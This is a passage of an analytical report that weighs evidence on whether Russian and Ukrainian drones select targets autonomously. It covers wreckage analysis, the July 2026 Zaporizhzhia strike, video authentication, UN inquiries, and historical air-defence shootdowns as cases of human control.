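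Three days before HUR published its findings, a Russian site, www1.ru, described the same kind of drone. *NVIDIA Module Found in Geran-2* (2025) says that a new Geran-2 carries a Jetson Orin and recognizes targets in flight, and that an operator can also fly it by video. The article would be valuable confirmation from the Russian side if its information came from the drone's makers or crews. But the word "found" in the headline suggests that the site was working from reports about wreckage, and those reports may well have been Ukrainian.

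### What Ukraine gains from these reports

The parts database exists to help cut off Russia's supplies. Ukraine's anti-corruption agency, NACP, says in *Engine, generator and several dozen foreign-made chips in the Russian UAV Granat-4* that the database helps with collecting evidence and investigating supply chains. Ukraine also passes its findings to other governments so that they can adjust their sanctions, according to Militarnyi's *New Components and Foreign Parts Manufactured in 2025 Discovered in Shahed Drones*. HUR therefore has a reason to draw attention to foreign chips, and a drone that uses an American computer to select its targets attracts more attention than one that uses it to navigate. But misidentifying the chips would damage Ukraine's case, because a sanctions official can check with the manufacturer.

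Ukraine also wants allies to pay for its drones. President Zelensky said in January 2025 that the country needed more investment from its partners to increase production, as the Institute for the Study of War notes. A Russian lead in AI strengthens that request.

Concern for morale could bias HUR's analysis in either direction. A drone that can't be jammed and finds its own targets is frightening, so HUR might prefer to portray Russian technology as crude. Ukrainian specialists have sometimes played down Russian AI. They found no advanced onboard computer in the Orion, and they told CSIS that footage of a Lancet attacking a Ukrainian naval drone looked more like an operator's steering than automatic guidance. So they do not call every Russian drone autonomous, although discrediting the enemy's advertising is also useful in wartime.

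Secrecy is the hardest of these interests to allow for. If HUR has read the V2U's software, it has good reasons not to publish it. Russia might learn how the examiners got in and encrypt the next version. Ukrainian soldiers may also be exploiting mistakes in the recognition network to hide their vehicles, and Russia could correct those mistakes if it knew of them. The lack of published data is therefore not a sign that HUR's claim is false, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether HUR is protecting good evidence or has none.

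### Reasons to believe the reports

Ukraine's control of the wreckage is a reason to take its analysis seriously as well as to be cautious about it. Its specialists have handled many Russian drones and can compare a new one with earlier versions, which an analyst abroad cannot do from photographs.

HUR also publishes enough for others to check what the parts are. War & Sanctions' *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025), the database entry for the Jetson in the Shahed, gives the module's exact name and manufacturer and includes a photograph that anyone can compare with a module from a shop. The entry does not cover where the drone fell, who removed the module or what its memory held.

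Manufacturers sometimes respond when their parts are reported in enemy drones. In Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, an Nvidia spokesperson said that the company does not sell Jetson Orin modules in Russia or design them for military use, and that it would cut off any distributor who broke US export controls. The spokesperson did not dispute that the module was genuine, but Nvidia could not have known what software the Russians had put on it.

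Repeated finds make it very unlikely that HUR invented the V2U or planted its parts. Long War Journal reproduces photographs of V2Us from HUR, Beskrestnov, Oleksiy Biloshitskyi and the Come Back Alive Foundation. HUR had also spotted the drone at a public event in Kazan, Russia, in September 2024, where tank school cadets posed with what appear to be V2Us. One of the photographs is credited to a Russian news agency.

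HUR's record on other weapons is also a reason to trust it. According to Odessa Journal's *Russia is using a new drone with LTE connectivity*, HUR examined a drone with a camera and two mobile modems and reported that an operator could guide it to the target. HUR did not present that drone as another autonomous weapon.

These checks justify a good deal of confidence in HUR's account of the V2U's parts, and some confidence in its judgement of what the drone could do. None of them tests the claim that the V2U's software selects targets.

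### Russian reports on Ukrainian drones

Russian examiners likewise have sole access to Ukrainian drones that fall on land Russia holds, and Russia has its own reasons to exaggerate. It can point to Western parts to portray the war as one against NATO, and claim that a drone was autonomous to accuse Ukraine of letting machines kill civilians. If Russian specialists published clear photographs of a Jetson from a captured drone, with a serial number that Nvidia could check, their identification would be as credible as one by HUR.

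Some Ukrainian statements would support a Russian claim that Ukraine has drones able to select targets. In May 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister, announced that Ukraine had tested a "mothership" drone in battle that could find and strike targets autonomously with two smaller drones. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that Fedorov, who later became defence minister and has since left that post, has also said that Ukraine is testing AI that selects targets independently in Crimea. These statements may be partly advertising, and they do not establish how any particular strike happened. If Russia claimed that software had chosen a particular victim, it would have to produce the same evidence from that drone as Ukraine would.

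### Tests for a reader

A reader can first check whether anyone outside the warring state physically examined the object. UN experts examined the missile debris in Kharkiv. CSIS published an outside analysis of the V2U but did not examine the drone itself. It relied on open sources and interviews, and took its data on parts from HUR's database. Outsiders who are only shown an object have not examined it, and it may not be the one used in the attack. After the Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026, Ukrainian officials showed reporters two other drones.

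An analysis is also more trustworthy if the state releases data that could prove it wrong. Outsiders can identify a circuit board from a sharp photograph, but to check a claim about target selection they would need the recognition model, the code that starts an attack and, for a particular strike, the flight log, all from a hashed copy of the drone's storage. A state that cannot publish these for security reasons could still let a few foreign specialists examine them in confidence and report whether they agree with its analysis. If it releases only a parts list, its description of the software is an assertion that readers cannot check.

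A reader should also check whether a report presents something a drone can do as something it did. HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, wrote of the V2U's "ability" to select targets. Trench Art's *Russia's New V2U A.I. Drone Hunts Ukraine's Best Weapons* describes the drone as flying and striking "all without human intervention" and as essentially impossible to jam, although HUR had published details of a modem through which a pilot could fly it.

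A finding can also lose its hedges when others summarise it. ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026) keeps HUR's wording that the module "may indicate" the use of AI in the missile. OECD's *Nvidia AI Microcomputer Found in New Russian Missile* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, says the same module "strongly implies" the use of AI. It is therefore worth reading HUR's own statement before relying on a summary.

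## How strong is the evidence on the Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026?

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front line, and killed three people. In August The New York Times reported that no pilot had been steering the drone and that its software was meant to choose the final target. Ukrainian officials had given the newspaper more evidence than HUR had published about the V2U, including a description of the software's code. There is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but weaker evidence that the software had picked a target, partly because it is unclear which drone the code came from.

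### The attack

That evening the regional governor, Ivan Fedorov, announced that a kamikaze drone had hit the grounds of a petrol station and damaged cars there. It killed an 18-year-old woman and a 41-year-old man and injured nine people, according to РБК-Україна's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* (2026). Fedorov did not name the type of drone. The Insider, a Russian news site that summarised the Times article, names three dead: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. It also says the drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded before reaching its target. Both accounts can be true if the building was close enough to the station for the blast to reach the cars.

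The reports disagree about when the attack happened. Ukraine's emergency service said it was in the morning, according to Шподарева's *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026), while prm.ua's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station* puts it in the afternoon. УНН's *росіяни від ранку атакують АЗС у Запоріжжі, є постраждалі* (2026) reported strikes on petrol stations in the city since the morning, one of which had injured three people, so there may have been several attacks. An investigator would need the exact time and place of the fatal explosion to know which radio records and wreckage belong to it.

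### Trials of an AI-equipped Molniya

The drone was a version of the Molniya, which an operator normally guides to its target. According to Meduza, Ukraine told the Times that Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. In late June Ukrainian police and soldiers shot down several of the new Molniyas with interceptor drones. sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026) reports that preliminary information pointed to Russia's 50th "Varyag" brigade as the unit using them.

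On 1 July Serhii Beskrestnov, the radio specialist who had inspected the V2Us and was by then advising the defence minister, published photographs of a Molniya that had attacked a site in Ukraine. The drone had a computer and a camera but no control antenna, according to ZN.UA's *Дрони "Молнія" почали атакувати об’єкти без антени управління* (2026).

Beskrestnov's account of what these drones could do changed within a week. On 1 July he said target search, navigation and attack would "soon" be fully autonomous. 24 Канал's *Россияне начали массово применять в Запорожье автономные дроны "Молния" с ИИ* (2026) reported that by 3 July he was warning that Russia had begun to use an autonomous version in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia. On 7 July, the day after the fatal strike, he said the drones could find and attack the target they needed, according to NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones,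 Shahed integration next* (2026).

He may have seen more drones in the meantime. But one of the reasons he gave NV was that the new system looked very similar to the V2U's, and it is uncertain how often the V2U selects its own targets. If "soon" was accurate on 1 July, the software was changing just before the strike, so a drone recovered in May or June might not show what the one used on 6 July could do.

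### Was anybody steering?

The recovered drones had video cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. According to Meduza, the drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting radio signals. A drone steered by radio has to transmit live video to its pilot. The lack of transmissions is especially useful evidence because it concerns the fatal flight itself, whether or not the examiners had wreckage from that drone.

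The lack of detected radio signals is good evidence only if someone was monitoring the right frequencies. According to ZN.UA, Beskrestnov had earlier warned that Russia was flying Molniyas on frequencies that most detectors cannot pick up. Meduza does not specify who monitored the group or with what equipment. Still, an undetected radio link would have needed an antenna, and the examiners found none on the drones they recovered.

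A fibre-optic cable would explain both the radio silence and the missing antennas. A fibre-optic Molniya was already in testing that July, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026). If the Molniya that Beskrestnov photographed carried only a computer and a camera, as he said, it cannot have been a fibre-optic model. The examiners should also have looked for a cable spool in the wreckage of the fatal drone.

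Together, this evidence makes it likely that nobody could steer the drone or call it off as it approached the station. It could still have been flying to a point somebody had set before launch.

### What the computer and the code add

Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers inside the drones. The computers may have been there only for terminal guidance, which Kohanets reports on other Molniyas in *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss*. An operator without a link could not have marked a target during the flight, so terminal guidance alone could explain the July drone only if somebody had loaded a picture of the target before launch.

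The Jetson may also have been there for navigation. Beskrestnov told NV that these drones have no satellite navigation and plot their course from camera images. Ukrainian experts found terrain images on an unencrypted module, and the drone could have compared these with the view below to stay on its route. A drone that flew to preset coordinates this way would need the camera, the Jetson and the images even if it could not recognise objects.

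The case for target selection therefore depends almost entirely on the code. The experts said the code showed what kinds of targets the drone had been trained to recognise and attack, and the reported example is propane tanks. If this is right, it is strong evidence of what the software was for, since a drone that only flies to a preset point does not need to recognise propane tanks. Beskrestnov said the drones usually run YOLOv5, as the V2U reportedly does. The standard version recognises 80 classes of everyday objects, which do not include propane tanks, so somebody would have had to train it to recognise them.

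Ukraine has not published the code with these accounts, so readers cannot check whether it contains a class labelled "propane tank" or whether the experts inferred one by testing the model on pictures. They also cannot check whether detecting a tank makes the drone dive at it, which is the most important step.

Times reporters saw the wreckage of two drones and photographed the Jetson in each. According to The Insider, Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins. This establishes that the two recovered drones contained a computer capable of image recognition. The only account of what was stored on the computers comes from the Ukrainian experts, and Ukraine, as a party to the war, has an interest in how the world sees its enemy's weapons.

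### Which drone did the module come from?

Neither of the two drones that the reporters saw killed the three people. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the fatal drone, which the Ukrainian investigators had examined, does not appear in the Times article.

It is less clear which drone the module they read came from. Meduza places the unencrypted computer in "the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia", which sounds like the fatal one, but Russia was sending these drones at the city in waves, so the phrase could mean another. The Insider refers only to "the module", just after describing Jetsons from other drones. Officials said some of the drones exploded, while others failed to detonate and stayed largely intact. A Molniya can carry up to five kilograms of explosives, so a module from a dud is much more likely to be readable, though one from an exploded drone might survive.

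If the module came from the fatal drone, its terrain images might show the route to this petrol station, and its target classes would be the ones loaded for this flight. If it came from a dud, investigators have to infer that the fatal drone carried the same software. That inference is reasonable because the drones look alike and attacked the same city in the same weeks, and it would be stronger if the dud had belonged to the same group of six. But Russia was still testing the design, and crews in a trial may well load different software onto identical-looking drones.

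The strength of the evidence also depends on how the wreckage reached the experts. According to 24 Канал, Beskrestnov had asked people on 1 July to notify him or their commanders if they found Russian drones or drone parts. This is a quick way to collect evidence, but several people may handle a part before anyone records where it came from.

Euromaidan Press reports that one of the intercepted Molniyas also had a circuit designed to blow it up when somebody opened the top cover. Whoever removed a readable module from such a drone must have worked carefully and probably took photographs, which could help identify the drone it came from. Oddly, the makers guarded the drone with explosives but left the software unencrypted. They may have expected the charge to destroy the software, or not bothered to encrypt a trial version.

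Ukraine could answer the question without revealing anything about the software. It would need to publish the module's serial number, a photograph of it inside the wreck, and the date and place of recovery.

### What was left for the software to choose

By the Ukrainian account, an operator programs the drone to fly to a specific target, such as a petrol station, and the software picks the final target as the drone approaches. On this account, people had already decided to attack this station. That fits a wider campaign against petrol stations. Gwara Media reported that Russia had used V2Us against stations in Kharkiv in May, and УНН's *Армія рф атакувала АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026) reported that another drone hit a station in Zaporizhzhia on 9 July and killed one person.

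Whether the software's role counts as target selection depends on what the target was. If it was the station, the software only had to decide which part to hit, which is close to terminal guidance. If it was a propane tank, the software was meant to select the target, because the crew did not know which tank the drone would attack. The second reading is better for an investigator, since a petrol station also contains pumps, a shop, cars and people, and it matters greatly which of these the drone dives at. Even then, the software was choosing among the objects at one site.

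In the September interview that Gwara Media summarised, Beskrestnov described a mode that leaves much more to the software, in which an operator can tell the drone to fly in a certain direction and attack the first warehouse it sees. If the crew on 6 July had given a similar instruction for petrol stations, the software would have chosen the station as well. The route stored in the fatal drone might show whether the crew or the software chose the station, depending on whether the route ended there or continued past it.

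The point of impact doesn't help establish whether the crew or the software selected the target, because the drone hit a building that probably neither had selected. A hit on a propane tank would have been some evidence that the software had found one, although preset coordinates could have led to the same tank. The drone may have hit the building on its way to a tank, or it may have crashed before its software had recognised anything. Nothing in the accounts suggests that the software selected the three people who died.

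### The five claims and the headlines

Applied to the fatal drone, the five claims from the start of this report come out as follows:

| Claim | Assessment |
|---|---|
| This type of drone can select targets | Probable, but it depends on unpublished code |
| This unit carried the software | Probable, and much firmer if the module came from this drone |
| The function was active on this flight | Plausible, but no published log or camera frame shows it |
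| The software chose the object that the drone struck | Not shown, and unlikely, since the drone hit a building by accident |
| No human approved the choice or could have stopped the drone | Probably nobody could have stopped it, but people had approved an attack on the station |

Meduza's summary begins with a drone "guided entirely by an experimental artificial intelligence system". This probably describes the steering correctly, but it leaves out the people who chose the destination. Katola's (2026) headline, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, states the fourth claim as fact. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) describes the deaths as occurring "without a human in the loop", which is true only if the target was something smaller than the station.

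OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-generated database entry, makes the strongest claim. It says the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station" and describes the case as one of the first confirmed. But according to the Ukrainian investigators, operators had chosen the station and the drone never reached its target.

Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report on Russian drones, made a narrower claim. According to The Insider, she called the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone using an autonomous system caused civilian deaths. This does not imply that the system picked the victims, and it allows for earlier deaths of soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports a Ukrainian manufacturer's statement that ten autonomous quadcopters, sent near Bakhmut two years earlier to destroy everything they encountered,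 had killed two Russian soldiers.

The Russian outlets Life.ru and Lenta.ru were both repeating Beskrestnov, so their coverage is not independent confirmation from the Russian side. Life.ru's *Без связи и контроля извне* (2026) presented the Molniya without an antenna as a success of Russian industry, and Lenta.ru's *На Украине рассказали об умных ударах российских «Молний» с ИИ* (2026) reported in September that Molniyas use AI to find and hit targets autonomously. Life.ru also described the site attacked before 1 July as a Ukrainian military one, a detail missing from ZN.UA's report of the same statement.

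## What can footage, witnesses and statements add to the wreckage?

The Russian crew would know what orders they had received and what they expected the drone to hit, which the wreckage in Zaporizhzhia could not show. Armies also publish video of many other strikes, often from the attacking drone's own camera, to advertise their successes. With the right footage or witness, an investigator may learn who or what chose a target even if nobody has recovered the drone.

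### Authenticating, placing and dating a video

The usual handbook for open-source investigation, which relies on public material such as social media posts, is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2022), from the UN human rights office (OHCHR). Suppose a Telegram channel posts a video of a drone diving on a truck. The investigator first saves the video, its web address and the account details, records who collected them and when, and calculates a hash of the file. This has to happen quickly because the platform or the user may delete the post.

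OHCHR recommends checking a video's source, file and content, and comparing the results. To check the source, investigators look at the account's earlier posts and its ties to either army. Even the earliest copy online may not be the original, since people may have shared the video in private groups first. The file may contain metadata, such as the recording date and the camera's coordinates. But platforms often remove or replace this when they convert a video for viewing, so investigators may have to rely on what the picture shows.

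Geolocation means working out where the events in a video took place, for example by matching a road junction and the roofs around it with satellite images. Chronolocation means working out when they took place. If a three-metre pole on flat ground casts a three-metre shadow, the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. It stands at that height at most twice a day, and the direction of the shadow distinguishes morning from afternoon. The investigator still has to establish the date, because the sun follows almost the same path on pairs of days either side of midsummer. A building that is burnt in one satellite image but intact in the previous one can narrow the date down.

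After all this, the investigator may know that a drone hit a truck at this junction at about 4 p.m. on 12 May, but not who chose the truck. OHCHR accepts that an incomplete clip can still be evidence, but the length of the recording matters here because a clip that begins five seconds before impact may leave out the moment when a pilot marked the truck.

### Signs of a pilot in the footage

If a drone blew itself up, footage from its own camera must normally have reached the ground over a video link before the impact. Somebody could have been watching, though a link that carried only video would not have let them steer. Drones that drop grenades and fly home can bring a recording back on a memory card, so a video from one of them does not prove there was a live link. On quadcopters made by the Chinese company DJI, figures for height, distance and battery charge normally appear on the operator's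 screen but not in the recording on the card, so a video that includes them probably came from the operator's screen.

A box around the target is harder to interpret, because either a person or software can draw it. If a cursor moves across the picture to a truck and a box then appears under it, a person probably marked the truck. But Radio Svoboda's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (2026), a report on Ukrainian military AI, quotes somebody praising software that spots a target from a kilometre away and puts a box around it when the human may not have seen it at all. The investigator then needs a ground station with the same software to find out what changes on the screen when an operator accepts the software's suggestion. The box might change colour, for example.

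Hesitation and re-aiming can also mislead. If a drone approaches one truck, breaks off and dives on another, the pilot may have changed their mind, or the software's confidence in the first truck may have dropped below its threshold. Behaviour that depends on understanding the scene is better evidence of a person. In some attacks around the Ukrainian city of Kherson, drones waited until a car had stopped and its passengers had opened the doors before dropping an explosive. Software that only detects cars would not produce that delay.

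Kallenborn suggests measuring how fast a weapon reacts, since a computer can respond more quickly than a person. People need about a fifth of a second to react to something they see, or six frames of video at 30 frames a second, plus any delay in the video link. If a truck swerves several times and the drone corrects its course within two frames each time, software was probably steering. Quick reactions don't show whether a human selected the target, though. Investigators also need the original file, because a platform may drop frames when it compresses an uploaded video.

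Many videos from FPV drones turn to static just before impact because the drone has dropped behind trees or buildings that block its signal. If the picture fails one second before impact, the drone's momentum may have carried it into the target. If it fails ten seconds before impact, and a second drone films the first one following a moving truck and hitting it, something on board must have steered the last part of the flight. The pilot could still have marked the truck as the target before the picture failed.

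Published footage also overrepresents piloted strikes, because armies choose which videos to release and a drone that attacks without a link sends no video. Armies leave much of their footage unpublished, so the lack of a video from a particular strike is not a sign that the drone was autonomous.

### The Lancet and the naval drone

ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet, has credited it with hitting fast-moving targets such as the Magura V7, a Ukrainian naval drone. CSIS writes that such reports suggest AI now plays a decisive role once an attack has begun. However, Ukrainian technical specialists told CSIS that an onboard algorithm could hardly have produced the manoeuvres in the video of the naval drone strike, and that an operator had probably steered the Lancet during the final approach. CSIS concludes that autonomous guidance is doubtful in this case.

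The specialists' opinion deserves some weight because they know the weapon, but it is far from certain. CSIS does not describe the manoeuvre that persuaded them, so readers cannot look for it themselves. Automatic tracking can also produce irregular flying, for instance if spray hides a boat and the tracker has to find it again. One possible example is a Lancet that, according to the Institute for the Study of War, locked onto an armoured vehicle and then swerved into a pile of debris. Conversely, a skilled pilot's steady approach may look automated.

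Researchers could test how reliable such judgements are by showing specialists 30 videos of test flights, half steered by pilots and half by software, without revealing which were which. A specialist who identified 15 correctly would have done no better than chance. Without results of this kind, nobody can estimate how often judgements from a single video are wrong.

Even if the specialists are wrong about the Lancet, a person probably selected the naval drone as the target. The disagreement is about who steered the final approach, and a Lancet operator would normally have chosen the target before that stage.

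### The attacks on civilians around Kherson

A UN inquiry has established human selection of targets more firmly than anyone has in the cases above, though it was not asking about autonomy. The Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, which the Human Rights Council set up in 2022, investigated Russian attacks with short-range drones on people in and around Kherson. Russian crews launched the drones from the Russian-held left bank of the Dnipro at towns and villages on the right bank.

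*They are hunting us* (2025), published by the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine in May, draws on interviews with 91 people, more than 600 Telegram posts and over 300 public videos, 124 of which the investigators geolocated. By October, when the Commission published its *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* (2025), the investigators had interviewed 226 people, examined over 500 videos and geolocated 247 of them. The October figures probably include some of the earlier material, and they also cover deportations.

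The Commission inferred the operators' intent from what the operators could see. It reasoned that the videos could only have come from the drones' own feeds. In the samples it reviewed, a pilot could watch through the camera in real time, select a target and release an explosive. Most attacks took place in daylight, the people and vehicles were visibly civilian, and the investigators identified no soldiers or military equipment at the scene. The drones still chased and struck these people and vehicles. The Commission concluded that the operators knew they were attacking civilians and meant to do so, and that the attacks were therefore war crimes. This argument requires that a human selected the target, because a clear view of the victim shows what an operator intended only if the operator was choosing whom to attack.

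Many of the videos have on-screen displays that match those of DJI drones, which suggests that they came from operators' screens. The investigators also identified and interviewed people in the videos. A 33-year-old man told them that in January 2025 a drone followed him along a street in Kherson and stopped above the tree where he was hiding. He jumped aside just before it dropped an explosive, which badly injured his leg. On 11 January, a Telegram channel posted a video of the attack. An interview like this protects against a faked video much better than geolocation alone.

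The threats on Telegram help to show intent but are weaker evidence of human selection. One post showed a map of a "red zone" and announced that Russian teams would destroy any transport there. A crew would also set an area and a target class before releasing an autonomous weapon. Only the footage shows that operators picked out individual cars and people.

In October the Commission also wrote that all the types of short-range drone in these attacks had live-streaming cameras, and that this left no doubt about what the perpetrators knew and intended. This argument was reasonable for the attacks it had examined but would be risky for later ones. One of the types it named was the Molniya, and by July 2026 Russia was attacking Zaporizhzhia with a version that had a camera but no antenna. An investigator who assumed that a pilot was watching because the drone was a Molniya would probably have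 been wrong.

The Commission could not investigate in the same way on both sides of the river. Russia left 35 written requests for access, information and meetings unanswered. The Commission looked into Russian allegations of Ukrainian drone attacks in occupied areas but reached no conclusion. The only residents it could safely interview had left those areas and had not seen attacks on civilian targets themselves.

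### Ten drones in "Terminator mode"

The best-known claim that Ukrainian drones have killed people without human approval comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the owner of a Ukrainian drone company, and no footage of the attack supports it. He spoke to New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. The magazine published its article on 10 June 2026, according to an Oxford Internet Institute notice with the same title, *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026).

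Kokhanovskyy said that around 2024 ten quadcopters flew to the front line in "Terminator mode", in which they would attack everything they found in a particular area. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying there was no connection to the drones and no video. He said his company had not repeated the trial. If he is right that there was no connection, nobody on the ground could have approved a target or stopped an attack after launch.

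It also means that nobody watched the attack through the drones' cameras. According to Tom's Hardware, piloted drones inspected the area afterwards, and the people who sent them concluded that the victims included "a couple of soldiers, one truck". They therefore inferred the deaths from what lay on the ground later. In a heavily contested area, artillery or a piloted drone could have killed the same soldiers. Pictures of the area just before the launch would help to rule this out, as would damage matching the quadcopters' warheads.

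Many outlets have repeated the story, but that does not make it better supported. OHCHR warns investigators about circular reporting, in which several reports that seem to agree all come from one source. The Oxford notice shows that the article exists and that one of the institute's professors commented on it, but it is not evidence that the trial happened. ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) rightly presented the story as a manufacturer's claim. Small Wars Journal wrote that the manufacturer had "confirmed" the killings, although he was the source of the claim.

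Two months later, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) gave a more careful account. It placed the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024, and noted that the Ukrainian government had not confirmed the test.

Kokhanovskyy has a motive to report a successful trial. He wants Ukraine to relax its rules, which prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, and he is building a system of 64 autonomous interceptor drones. A success would help him argue for both. But there is a modest reason to believe him, because he was describing something that those rules appear to forbid, which could cause trouble for him and his government.

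Ukrainian military officials say humans still decide on the use of lethal force, according to Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom* (October 2026). This doesn't refute Kokhanovskyy, because their statement is about general practice now and could be true even if one company and one unit ran an exceptional trial two years earlier.

The trial is plausible, since cheap quadcopters and public object detectors already existed in 2024. It is less certain that the drones killed anyone. The commander of the unit that launched them could confirm which mode the drones were in, and the original inspection video could show what the piloted drones found. With an exact date and place, researchers could also look for Russian records of the two deaths.

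### Orders, intercepts and the people who launched the drone

If Kokhanovskyy is telling the truth, his statement establishes that the attack mode was on and that nobody could intervene, which wreckage can rarely show. Members of a launch crew know first-hand which mode they set, whether they had a picture on the screen and whether anybody approved the target. Their officers know what the crew was supposed to attack.

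People near the target, like the villagers in Velykyi Burluk, seldom know any of this. Witnesses to a chemical attack can often say more about the weapon, because their symptoms may point to the chemical. This is one reason the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) interviews them.

An order may establish what the crew was meant to do. "Destroy the truck at the junction" implies that somebody had already selected a truck, while "release six drones over the road for ten minutes" implies that no specific target had been chosen. The crew may not have followed the order, so the investigator still needs evidence of what happened on the flight.

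Kallenborn suggests that states may intercept orders or discussions about plans to use lethal autonomy. He also mentions laws, policies and public statements, but these mainly show whether a claim of autonomous use is plausible. An intercepted conversation during the attack would be more useful. If one crew member told another to take the second truck and the drone hit it seconds later, a person almost certainly selected it. If nobody spoke, the pilot may have had no need to.

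Intercepts usually come from the opposing side, which decides what to publish. A short extract may leave out a sentence that changes its meaning, and soldiers use slang that outsiders misunderstand. An outside analyst would need the complete recording, its time and frequency, and evidence that the voices belonged to the crew that launched this drone.

Captured operators can explain what an intercept leaves unclear, but some may say what they think their captors want to hear. The Third Geneva Convention forbids captors to coerce prisoners of war and requires prisoners to give only their name, rank, date of birth and service number. An operator whom prosecutors suspect of killing civilians also has a reason to claim that the software chose them. Defectors can speak more freely, although a dramatic story may help them get asylum or attention. A statement is more convincing if it harms the person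 who makes it, as when an operator admits to picking a civilian.

Investigators can test a witness by asking for details that few outsiders know. A Lancet operator had mentioned an AI aid called "Ira", and when CSIS looked for traces of it, it found software called IRRA in ZALA's civilian drones. This suggests that the operator knew the product. CSIS goes further and infers that the military and civilian drones run the same software. Before showing a captured operator any equipment, an investigator could ask him to draw the menu in which crews choose an attack mode, then compare the drawing with a recovered ground station. Interviewing crew members separately makes it harder for them to agree on a story.

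Identifying the crew may also lead investigators to documents. The Commission of Inquiry identified individual drone operators and traced their units to Russia's "Dnepr" Group of Forces. In July 2025 the group's commander told the Russian defence minister about a control system that helped the group "keep track of" how it used its drones. If that system stores data on individual flights, the group may hold records of how its crews selected their targets.

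## Would complete records settle whether a human was in control?

Even if the "Dnepr" group handed over all its flight records, and they showed which operator had approved each target, an investigator might still not know whether the operator had understood the picture on the screen or had time to object. Inquiries into air-defence crews that shot down the wrong aircraft had the same difficulty, even though they had much better evidence than a drone wreck provides.

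### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, shot down an Iran Air Airbus, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles to them, recorded its radar data and the airliner's transponder signals. Navy investigators under Rear Admiral William Fogarty could therefore compare what the system measured with what the crew believed.

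The airliner had taken off seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. A crew member reported a transponder code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, but the recordings contained only a civilian code from the airliner. The investigators thought the crew member's equipment had probably still been pointed at the airfield and had picked up a military aircraft there. Others then called out that the aircraft was diving towards the ship. Some later recalled it being below 8,000 feet and descending, but the recordings showed it at about 12,000 feet and climbing. The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire about three minutes and forty seconds after learning of a possible threat.

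Fogarty's report found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data had probably misled the crew. This slightly understates the system's role in the error. The large displays in front of the captain did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had to work that out from successive altitude readings during a gun battle. The investigators themselves recommended changing the displays.

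A human selected the target by the usual definitions, since Rogers chose to fire at this aircraft, but he thought it was a fighter. The recordings prove that he was wrong, but they cannot fully explain why his crew thought the aircraft was diving. One later explanation is that Aegis had given the airliner a new track number, and its old number had passed to an American aircraft descending far away. Anyone who typed in the old number would have read a falling altitude. The captain of the USS Sides, a nearby frigate, judged that the same aircraft was not a threat, so a different conclusion was possible that morning.

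### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that classifies the aircraft and missiles it tracks and indicates which ones to shoot down. In its automatic mode, it can fire without a further command. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets, killing three airmen.

On 23 March a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado that was returning from a mission. A British board of inquiry reconstructed what the system had displayed. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because of its flight path. It had also sent the coded query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and received no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

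Looking beyond the crew's decision to fire, the board criticised the system's broad criteria for recognising such missiles. It also found that the crew had been trained on generic threats but not on how to spot a false alarm. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, which made it harder to check with the wider air-defence network. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the jet would probably have changed course and the system would have reclassified it. So although the crew had the authority to refuse to fire, they had little time to decide and no obvious reason to refuse.

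According to the defence analyst Paul Scharre, the US Navy F/A-18 lost on 2 April was shot down after the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready in case the crew had to shoot, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. A log of these events would show a human command followed immediately by a launch, although on this account the officer had not yet decided to fire.

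Researchers have drawn different conclusions from the Patriot cases. The research organisation CNA (2018) lists the Navy jet case among its examples of fallible human judgement. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, treat the Patriot as one of four air-defence systems whose failures show how automation has weakened the operator's role. A US Defense Science Board task force came closer to their view in 2005. It found that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more oversight of the system.

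### Flight 752 and the missing half of the record

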